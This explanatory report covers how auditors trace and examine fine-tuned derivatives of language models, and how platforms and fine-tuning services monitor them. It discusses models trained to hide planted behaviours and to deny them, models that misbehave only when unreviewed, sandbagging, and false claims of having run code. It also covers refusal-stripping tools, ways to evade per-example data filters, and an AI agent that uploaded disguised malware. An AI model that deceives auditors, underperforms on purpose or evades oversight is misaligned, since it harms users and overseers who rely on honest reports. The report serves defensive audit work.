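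Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, studied what student models learn through distillation. They gave distilled models competition maths problems and difficult science questions, then split the answers into sentences. For each sentence, they calculated the probability that the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student would each have written it at that point. To make long and short sentences comparable, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, a sentence of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

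If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.1, the team attributes the sentence to the teacher. If the two give it similar probabilities but the distilled student gives it a much higher one, the sentence is "boosted", meaning distillation strengthened a tendency the student already had. Together, these two kinds made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Sentences attributed to the teacher were especially common early in an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its work.

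An auditor can use the method to explain a known case of distillation but not to identify an unknown teacher. The auditor has to suspect a particular teacher, obtain its token probabilities and have a copy of the student from before distillation. Even then, a high score for the suspected teacher would be weak evidence by itself, because another strong reasoning model might also assign the sentences a higher probability than the original student does, so the auditor would need controls, as in the next-token test. Casper and colleagues mention one query-only method from 2025 that might trace descent between models of different designs, but they list distillation among the cases that current methods neglect.

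### Watermarks and proofs of training

A developer can make tracing easier by marking a model before release. Some watermarks slightly favour certain tokens as the model generates text, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch these off. Other watermarks are part of the weights. The developer may train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise directly to the weights.

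The noise can be very small because the developer can check for it across many weights at once. Suppose the developer changes each of a million weights by +0.0001 or −0.0001, following a secret list of signs, and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each change is 0.5% of that standard deviation. To test a suspect model, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and takes the average. An unmarked model should give about 0, with a standard error of 0.02/√1,000,000, or 0.00002. The marked model should give about 0.0001, which is five standard errors above 0.

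A watermark has to survive whatever downstream developers do to the model. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after common changes such as quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning. Some marks in the weights are much harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. A stronger mark lasts longer but is easier to notice and more likely to harm performance. Watermarks can't help trace models that developers released without one. When Casper and colleagues checked developers' documentation for tampering evaluations, they also looked for provenance methods and found no mention of any.

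Cryptographic proofs of training offer stronger evidence. The developer publishes codes that commit it to particular starting weights, training data and final weights without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that a stated training procedure, run on that data, turns the starting weights into the final ones. In principle, the security firm could prove that it started from the company's model and left certain data out, while keeping its exploit examples private.

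These proofs require far too much computation for a full training run with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of data. Fine-tuning uses much less data, so proofs for derivatives may become practical sooner, but the model is just as large. Current proofs mostly cover simple facts, such as whether the training data included a certain file. It is much harder to state a safety procedure precisely enough to prove that someone followed it. Someone also has to issue, store and check the certificates. Casper and colleagues expect proofs to be useful for safety only in niche applications. Proofs also depend on the developer's cooperation, which an anonymous uploader of an "uncensored" model has no reason to give.

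### What a match leaves open

An auditor can't tell what a model can do just by knowing its parent. A good tracing tool should identify GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as relatives, yet GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits.

A small edit can remove a model's refusals while leaving its weights and its answers to ordinary questions almost identical to its parent's, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the model still refuses what its parent refused. If a tool finds no match, the model may be original, but it's also possible that its parent is missing from the database, that it was trained on another model's outputs in a way that left no trace in its weights, or that its developer disguised its origin.

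In the invented case, a match between the agent and the company's model would justify sending the warning about the string that disables refusals. The testing business would still have to try the string on its own agent, because the security firm's training might have removed the weakness.

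## Examining a modified model for what has changed

Once an auditor knows that the security firm's version came from the company's model, they can use the original as a baseline. The auditor can rerun the company's tests on both models, add tests for the subject of the fine-tuning, compare the models' behaviour and internal activity, and then examine the firm's training data. If the firm won't share the data, the auditor can try to infer what was in it.

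### Rerunning the original tests

The auditor should test both the original and the modified model, rather than compare the modified model's score with the original's published one. Both should run in the same scaffold, with the same tools and limits, so that the auditor doesn't mistake the effect of a change in software settings for an effect of training. Such a change greatly altered GLM-5.3's score at Japan's AI Safety Institute.

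Both models attempt the same exercises, so the auditor can compare their results on each one. In the invented case, the firm's version solved the 3 exercises that the original solved and 9 others. If the training had made no difference, each exercise on which the models disagreed would have been equally likely to favour either one. The chance of all nine favouring the firm's version would be 1 in 512, or (½)⁹. Forty exercises are therefore enough to show that the firm's version is better at them, but not to measure precisely how much better.

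The original tests may not cover what the fine-tuning taught, so the auditor needs new exercises in the firm's speciality that don't appear in the firm's training data. The auditor also needs a refusal test and some open-ended questions, because training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on others. For the testing business's agent, the auditor needs to repeat the whole set with its browser and terminal available.

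Even a long list of tests covers only the changes somebody thought to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding unexpected differences. In the simplest, a language model compares two models' outputs and describes how they differ. An improved version did about as well as a method that analyses internal features. Comparing outputs is a good place to start, because the auditor needs only the models' answers.

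### Comparing the models' internal activity

Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internal activity or weights to find what training changed. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The auditor gives both models the same text and subtracts:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text.

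Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculated the difference in activations between a model and its fine-tuned version for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then averaged it at each position. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the averages contained clear traces of its subject.

The team read the traces with two techniques, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope translates δ into the tokens it most resembles. In most groups of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. Steering adds an enlarged copy of δ to the model's activations while it writes. When the team steered a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started describing a cake-baking method.

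The team tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the traces, could send five prompts to both models, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases and gave a detailed, mostly correct account in 30%. An agent without the traces did so in 39% and 1% of cases, respectively, even with 50 prompts.

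For most of these models, naming the right topic was enough to count towards the 91%. With the security firm's version, the method might reveal that the model was trained on exploits, but not how good it had become at writing them. The auditor could use that result to decide what to test.

### Why the traces fade

Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The trace is therefore probably a form of overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training examples.

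More varied training removes most of the trace. When the team added 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents of false facts, the trace weakened considerably, and with 40,000 unrelated texts the agents could no longer reliably name even the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Developers have ordinary reasons to mix in general data, such as preserving a model's other abilities, so the method can fail even when nobody is hiding anything.

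A later method copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a team that also included Minder, compared logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For token v after text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

At each point in a collection of web text, the program lists the tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. If "cake" rises slightly in thousands of unrelated contexts, it gets a high count, even if it never becomes likely enough to appear in an answer.

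This method found more relevant tokens than the earlier one at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated texts per training document. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without the auditor having to guess them. The program can also separate subjects. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and programming, it produced a group of tokens for each subject, plus a group of words in capitals from the training documents' headings.

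The auditor needs the full list of logits from both models, which many commercial services don't provide, and the models must divide text into the same tokens. Two-thirds of the planted biases went unnoticed, so a clean result is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

More elaborate methods look for the internal features behind a change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to describe both models' activations with a shared set of features, prioritising those that differ. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it isolated features that caused the new behaviour, and the team could use these features to reduce it. The method outperformed similar feature-based methods but only matched simpler ones, so its main advantage is in repairing a model.

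### Behaviour that appears only in certain conditions

A derivative can also behave normally in every test and differently in a situation that the auditor didn't try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for this by training the model a little further. The auditor picks a suspected behaviour, writes a few hundred blatant examples of it, and trains on them for about 100 steps while updating only a small fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it. The score is

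R = behaviour after training a fraction p of the weights / behaviour after training all of them

The team first built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but the new method distinguished all five. It usually worked best when 3% to 10% of the weights were trained, since training too few taught the models nothing and training too many taught the controls as well.

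It also worked on a released model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so it is still unclear how much the method would add.

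For a capability audit, the most worrying hidden behaviour is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. A derivative's low score is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a skill. Brief training on similar exercises might show whether the skill is hidden or missing, because recovering a skill should take less training than learning one. However, Kane and colleagues tested behaviours, not skills.

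### Auditing agents with access to the training data

Running all these checks by hand takes time. Auditing agents are AI systems that investigate a model by choosing prompts, running tests and writing a report.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could also run a standard test of harmful requests, adapt that test to patterns in the data, and write code. It then rated the fine-tuned model's risk from 0 to 10.

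The team audited eight models from deliberate attacks and five from harmless fine-tuning, each 20 times with each set of tools. The attackers' examples would have passed a filter that checked them one at a time. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at thresholds that allowed different false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
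|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no data | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined, using data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Talking to the models was almost useless without the training data, because the agent needed the data to know which kinds of prompt to try. So a developer who lets an auditor chat with a derivative but not see its training data is withholding the most useful evidence.

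The 56.2% detection rate is unreliable because it depends on allowing a single false alarm. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one error, and allowing none lowers detection to 6.2%. With one error in 100 audits, the true false-alarm rate could exceed 5%, and the harmless group contained just five models. Combining ten audits looks more dependable, since it caught about half of the attacks with no false alarms.

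In some of the false alarms, the agent had correctly found that harmless fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals. One model trained in Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Egler and colleagues counted these cases as errors because the developer had no bad intent, but they could be correct findings for someone auditing the model's safety. A harder problem is that a capable agent can also talk an unaltered model into misbehaving, so the auditor should always try the same prompts on the original.

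### Auditing agents without the data

An outside auditor often has only the finished model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well an agent can audit under that constraint. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit to it when asked.

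The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best of 12 additional tools raised the rate to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text rather than as an assistant. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

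Success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger kind. On this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of the models in Minder and colleagues' experiment had also learned from synthetic documents, which is another reason not to expect 91% in practice.

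Giving an auditing agent a useful tool doesn't always improve the audit. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making models continue plain text, it never used it. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

Real audits would be harder in two respects. The agent could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, whereas an auditor who made ten accusations to get one right would soon lose credibility. Every model also had something to find, so the main test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. And since the planted behaviours mostly concern conduct rather than capabilities, the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would notice that a model had gained skill at writing exploits.

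### Inferring undisclosed training data

If a developer won't disclose its training data, an auditor can test whether the model's answers resemble a particular dataset. The older approach measures whether specific records are unusually predictable to the model, but it can fail badly when those records are compared with simpler texts. In one comparison, ChatGPT's imitations of conversations between patients and doctors were more predictable to a model trained on real conversations than the real ones were.

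That comparison comes from *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (August 2026), in which Huang, Wu and colleagues compare whole collections of text instead of single records. The auditor needs only the model's answers and a sample of the suspected dataset.

The questions must not lead the model towards the suspected subject, since almost any model will sound medical if asked about symptoms. The auditor therefore starts with blank prompts or common phrases such as "in conclusion". A program slightly alters the meaning of each answer, turns the result into a new prompt and sends it to the model. By default, this continues until the auditor has 2,000 answers to compare with 2,000 records from the dataset.

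The comparison gives extra weight to words that are typical of a collection:

r(w) = √f(w) × log(f(w) / g(w))

where f(w) is the word's frequency in the collection and g(w) its frequency in general language. A word that makes up 1% of the collection and 0.01% of general language scores 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46. The overall similarity is

similarity = m / e^(kγ)

where m measures how closely the two collections agree in meaning, γ measures how differently they use typical words, and k sets the penalty for that difference. Two medical collections can agree in meaning but still score low if their vocabularies differ.

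One test used a Qwen model trained on reworded patient conversations. Its answers scored 0.67 (0.725/1.082) when compared with other conversations from the same website, and 0.45 (0.469/1.050) when compared with ChatGPT's imitations. The auditor concludes that the developer used the dataset only if the score is above 0.5 by more than chance could explain.

The team reports that in experiments on three small open-weight models and three pairs of datasets, the method correctly identified 95.62% of cases where the developer had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of cases where the developer had not. These rates are averages over the thresholds that worked well in the same experiments, so they would probably be worse on unfamiliar data. The method also gave the right answer for a version of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano that the team had fine-tuned through the company's service.

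The method also works less well when the suspected data is a small part of a large mixture, or when two sources are very similar. It can only confirm a suspicion, so an auditor could check the security firm's model against a known collection of exploits but couldn't use the method to discover a collection they didn't already know about.

Huang and colleagues warn that the same procedure can invade people's privacy. To show what a model was trained on, the auditor has to make it produce text like its training data, and some of that text may be memorised. In their tests, the model's answers revealed more than 20% of the personal identifiers they sought. The similarity score also exposed the make-up of the training data. For a model trained on both Delaware and Arizona court decisions, the score was highest when the reference sample contained them in the same proportions.

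An auditor therefore needs permission to do this, limits on who sees the answers, and a rule for deleting them. In the firm's case, the answers might reveal flaws that its clients haven't yet fixed.

Other methods recover how a developer prepared the data. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inferring whether a model learned from an original prompt or from a version that another AI had rewritten. The auditor trains a similar model on a known mixture of both, learns how each affects its token probabilities, and looks for the same pattern in the audited model. This could help check a developer's account of its methods. However, the auditor must already know that the example was in the training data and needs access to the original model.

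### Screening 100,000 derivatives

Since nobody can examine every derivative this closely, an auditor would have to screen them first with a quick test. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 derivatives, 1% of them dangerous, and the screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
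| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The screen flags 5,850 models, but only 900 (about 15%) are dangerous. Most of the flagged models are harmless because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1 among those screened. If only 0.1% of derivatives were dangerous, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be.

A flag is therefore a reason to test a model, not to remove it. Japan's institute estimated that its hacking test costs $679 per model. At that rate, testing all 100,000 models would cost $67.9 million. Testing only the flagged ones would cost about $4 million, but would leave 100 dangerous models untested.

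A stricter screen, with the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate that Egler and colleagues report for all their tools, would flag 1,552 models, of which 562 would be dangerous. The full tests would cost about $1.1 million, but the screen would miss 438 dangerous models. Missing that many might be acceptable if the danger were rude answers, but not if it were help with a biological weapon.

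Running a second screen on the flagged models would help if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, 810 dangerous models and about 248 harmless ones would then remain flagged. But a harmless model with slightly weakened refusals would probably fail a second refusal test too, so the second screen should use different evidence, such as the training data.

That evidence is often missing. Jewitt and colleagues could trace the training data of only a minority of models, so an agent that depends on the data couldn't properly screen the rest. Screening a public platform also misses the versions that people keep on their own machines.

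### Which derivatives deserve a full test

Popularity is a sensible first criterion for choosing which derivatives to test. If their downloads are as concentrated as those across Hugging Face, about 1,500 of the 100,000 derivatives would account for nearly all use. A derivative that many other developers build on is also worth testing, because its faults can spread to their versions.

An auditor should also select models to test by subject and by the strength of the base model, to catch a specialist model that a few people download for a bad reason. A strong model with extra training on exploits or virology needs a full test even if it has only ten downloads, while a weak model tuned to write poetry doesn't. A quantized copy usually needs only a short rerun of the original tests.

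Casper and colleagues count thousands of models without safeguards. Most have much the same skills as their base models, so auditors don't need to test each one for dangerous skills. It would be better to test one or two good examples for each strong base model, or to rely on the upstream developer's test of a version without safeguards if it published one. Versions whose makers also added new training or tools still need their own tests.

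### Who could pay

For a company that sells its derivative, testing is an ordinary business expense. Spending $679 and some staff time would burden the testing business less than an agent that breaks into the wrong network would harm its customer. Companies that fine-tune models for customers could include a basic audit in the price. The simplest version of Egler and colleagues' agent cost about $1 per audit, while the fine-tuning itself cost an average of $120. Combining ten audits would cost at least $10, or about 8% of the average fine-tuning cost.

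A volunteer who shares an adapter for free has no income to pay for an audit, and a compulsory fee would push some people to upload elsewhere or omit the parent model's name. The upstream developer and the hosting platform both benefit from the volunteer's work and could share the cost of testing the few free derivatives that need it. Public institutes are better placed to test for the most serious dangers, and those in Japan, Britain and the United States have already done so with Z.ai's models.

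The auditor should choose the tests and be free to publish the result, whoever pays for the audit. Otherwise, a developer could commission several audits and release only the most favourable one as advertising.

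## Monitoring at fine-tuning services and model-sharing platforms

The security firm in the invented case downloaded its model from a public platform and may have rented processors to train it. The testing business may have found tools for its agent in an online directory. The platform, the cloud provider and the directory could each have noticed part of what the two firms were building. If the security firm had fine-tuned a closed model instead, that model's developer could have seen nearly all of the training.

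### Who still offers fine-tuning of closed models

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared how eight leading developers protected their models. Three of the developers let customers fine-tune closed models.

| Developer | Models open to fine-tuning in November 2025 | Service in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock | Still open |
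| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, through Vertex AI | Still open |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, plus o4-mini by reinforcement learning | Closing in stages |

Only Google offered its leading model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2026 entries for Anthropic and Google are based on an article by Tessl, a software company, about OpenAI's decision to close its service. Microsoft also had a guide to fine-tuning on its Foundry service in May 2026.

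OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off those who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, so a version trained just before the deadline will last little more than a week. The announcement covers only the self-serve platform, so it doesn't rule out private arrangements with large customers.

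The closure removes one way of stripping refusals from closed models, but it could also reduce the amount of fine-tuning that anyone oversees. Customers who still want a specialised model can fine-tune an open-weight one, and Tessl points out that LoRA and QLoRA remain available for this. If OpenAI's customers fine-tune open-weight models on their own machines, nobody else will check their data. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, seven of the eight developers had published the weights of at least one model, none with tamper-resistant safeguards.

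### What a fine-tuning service can check

A fine-tuning service has information that auditors of public models usually lack. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, shows the record the company creates for each job. The record includes the customer's organisation, the base model, the training file, the settings and the number of tokens. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model from the last three passes through the data. An auditor with access to these records and copies wouldn't need to infer the base model from the fine-tuned model's answers.

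The training files can also be short enough for a person to read. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. But services rely mainly on automatic checks. Egler and colleagues list three kinds already in use: filtering the training data, testing the finished model and moderating its use. Some methods also change the training itself, for example by adding safety examples.

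Microsoft described the first two in its documentation in 2025. If its filter finds harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories of content caused the failure and does not charge for the job. If the job succeeds, Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

These checks are designed to find harmful content rather than dangerous skills. The categories in Microsoft's sample error message are hate, self-harm and violence, and the security firm's exploit examples might contain none of these. To find out whether training has made a model better at hacking, a service would have to run a hacking test before and after training, as an auditor would. The service is well placed to do this because it has both models and can run them with identical settings.

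Attackers can defeat screening that judges each training example separately. A service therefore also needs to test the finished model and watch how people use it.

Account checks make imperfect screening more useful. Suppose a service catches half of all hostile jobs and closes an account the first time it catches one. An attacker who needs five training runs to get a good result has a (½)⁵, or about 3%, chance of completing all five. This assumes that the service's errors are independent and that the attacker can't open another account. If new accounts require only an email address, an attacker can easily replace a closed one. Verifying a company's identity or payment details makes this harder.

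Monitoring can also burden honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer insists that a rejected file was clean and complains that the company hasn't explained what triggers the block. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests after training on the same data and settings that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These are anecdotes, and outsiders can't check whether the data was harmless. A customer who gets no explanation can't correct a mistake, but a detailed explanation would also help attackers. Letting customers appeal to a human reviewer would help honest ones without publishing the filter's rules.

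A service can also withdraw a model completely. When OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, all fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same day, and OpenAI won't have to find them or persuade their owners to delete them.

Withdrawal doesn't undo what a customer has already done with the model's answers. The service may also see very little of the customer's scaffold beyond the prompts it receives.

### Hosted training and cloud providers

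Some companies fine-tune open-weight models for customers, who choose a base model and supply the data. Such a company could log the same details as OpenAI and run the same tests. The main difference is that the customer may be able to download the finished weights or adapter, and could then keep using the model even if the company closed their account.

A cloud provider that only rents out processors normally sees much less. It knows who pays, how many processors they use and for how long, and how much data they transfer, but it doesn't routinely inspect what is on the machines. Fine-tuning a small model hardly shows up in those records, because by the earlier estimate one processor could train a model with 6.9 billion weights on the security firm's 30 million tokens in less than an hour. A rule that flagged every rental this small would constantly flag students and small businesses.

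Large models are harder to run unnoticed. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, says that model needs at least 217 GB of memory. The model has 753 billion weights, so this allows about 2.3 bits per weight and must refer to a heavily quantized copy. Even that copy needs three processors with 80 GB of memory each, which would cost about $9 an hour to rent at the price assumed earlier. Few individuals own such hardware, so many users would have to rent it. A provider could ask these customers to identify themselves, but its rental records would not show whether they were attacking networks or defending them.

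Customers have good reasons to object to closer inspection. A training file may contain patients' letters, a company's source code or, in the security firm's case, flaws its clients haven't fixed. A provider that copied all this into a monitoring system would create a new target for thieves.

Privacy commitments can also keep information from the upstream developer. For the models it hosts from other companies, Microsoft promises not to share customers' prompts and outputs with the model's developer or use them for training. The models don't store prompts or outputs, although a content filter, if switched on, screens them in real time. These protections are sensible for a customer such as a hospital, but they also prevent the developer from learning from Microsoft's records how customers use its model. Microsoft also keeps little information from its fine-tuning checks, retaining only the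 final verdict on whether a model can be deployed. A later auditor could see that the model had passed, but not which questions were in the test or how close the model had come to failing.

A reasonable compromise would be for providers to keep a record of each fine-tuning job for a fixed period without inspecting the job's contents. The record could include the customer's identity, the base model, checksums of the training file and finished weights, and the test scores. If a dangerous derivative turned up later, an investigator could search the records for its checksum, and the provider would open the data only in response to a specific report. This wouldn't catch unreported misuse, but it would preserve evidence that providers might otherwise delete or never collect.

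### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Model-sharing platforms can examine a model's complete file, including its weights, but they usually don't see how the model was trained or what people do with it after downloading it.

Hugging Face's main rules are in its content policy. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, has a version dated 10 April 2025 that was still current in October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). Before uploading, users must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

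Hugging Face can restrict a model without deleting it. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible in feeds and the trending list, asking the owner to make it private, limiting who can download it, or disabling access. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a model and that the report opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence, but the discussion also alerts the uploader.

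Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The last tag comes from Heretic, a program that removes refusals. These models make up only about 0.2% of the platform's total. In the 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories in a search for models with altered safeguards. The lower count in 2026 doesn't show a decline, because Sokhansanj's total came from a search of repositories and Stokel-Walker's from three tags. Counting tags also misses models that their makers didn't tag.

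In early October, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

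Judging a model partly by its marketing is defensible because the description is often the best evidence of what its maker intended. GitHub, for example, considers how a project's makers configure, describe and support an AI tool when deciding whether it breaks the site's rules on synthetic media. But if a platform relies almost entirely on the description, an uploader can avoid removal by giving the same weights a less suggestive name. Removing every model tagged "uncensored" would similarly lead uploaders to drop the tag, and researchers would lose their easiest way to count these models.

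Platforms would do better to consider what the base model can do and what the uploader added. A weak model without refusals deserves little attention, whatever its name. A copy of GLM-5.3 that has only lost its refusals adds fairly little risk while the official release remains on the same platform, because the official release's safeguards are easy to bypass. A copy with extra training on attacks could add much more risk, and Hugging Face could restrict access to it until someone had tested it.

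Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the company Protect AI automatically scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code. These scans look for files that would attack the person who downloads them, but they can't show whether a model would help that person attack others.

The scans can fail even at their narrower purpose. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that, on 24 November, uploaded a password- and key-stealing program disguised as a small Llama model. Five hours later the same account uploaded another fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no real victim.

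### Deepfake adapters

Image models provide the clearest evidence of what platforms can see and how much they leave up. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a platform for image models, for models made to imitate real people. They found nearly 35,000, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

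About 96% of the models targeted women. The subjects ranged from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many models had descriptions indicating that they were for making sexual images without consent. Their makers often used LoRA, which can produce an adapter from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

The totals count models and downloads, not images or victims. Some people may never have used the model they downloaded, while others may have made thousands of images with one copy. The totals still show an organised, public supply of models with a large audience.

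Civitai has since deleted many such models, but some reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a separate website, built by volunteers, where users can enter a deleted model's name, old link or checksum and get a link to the new copy. Platforms could share the same checksums to block exact copies at upload. A slightly altered copy would get past that check, but a provenance test might still detect it.

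A removed adapter can also be remade quickly, so deletion works best against people who want a finished model without collecting pictures and training one themselves. The download figures suggest there are many such people.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that in tests by the watchdog AI Forensics, seven of nine leading image tools on the platform would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must cover more than those nine tools.

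These cases are easier to judge than a language model without refusals. An adapter made to produce sexual images of a particular woman has no defensive use, and its purpose is often clear from the filename. When such a model stays online, it is most likely because the platform isn't looking hard enough.

Other companies can also help, since each can stop some of the abuse that the others miss. Partnership on AI suggests that model developers screen their training data, application developers add filters and ways for users to report abuse, and social media platforms limit the spread of the images.

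### The case for hosting models without safeguards

People who publish language models that don't refuse requests argue that they are restoring a general tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing safety training "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal helped make this easy, said he was "a bit torn".

When Hugging Face's own systems were attacked in July 2026, its staff had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog, reports that the attacker ran tens of thousands of automated actions, and advises security teams to have a model running on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but the problem is real, because defenders have to submit genuine attack code for analysis and a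 cautious filter may not be able to tell them from the attacker.

GitHub has long accepted a similar argument for ordinary software. It allows people to publish exploits and malware for research because it considers this a net benefit to security, and it assumes they have good intentions. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may restrict an item to disrupt an ongoing attack.

Auditors can also benefit from public copies of models with the refusals removed. A small institute can use one to test a model's skills without removing the refusals itself, provided it checks that the edit hasn't damaged the model. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

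The main objection is about scale. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is very different from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, called these models "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against the attacks they might assist.

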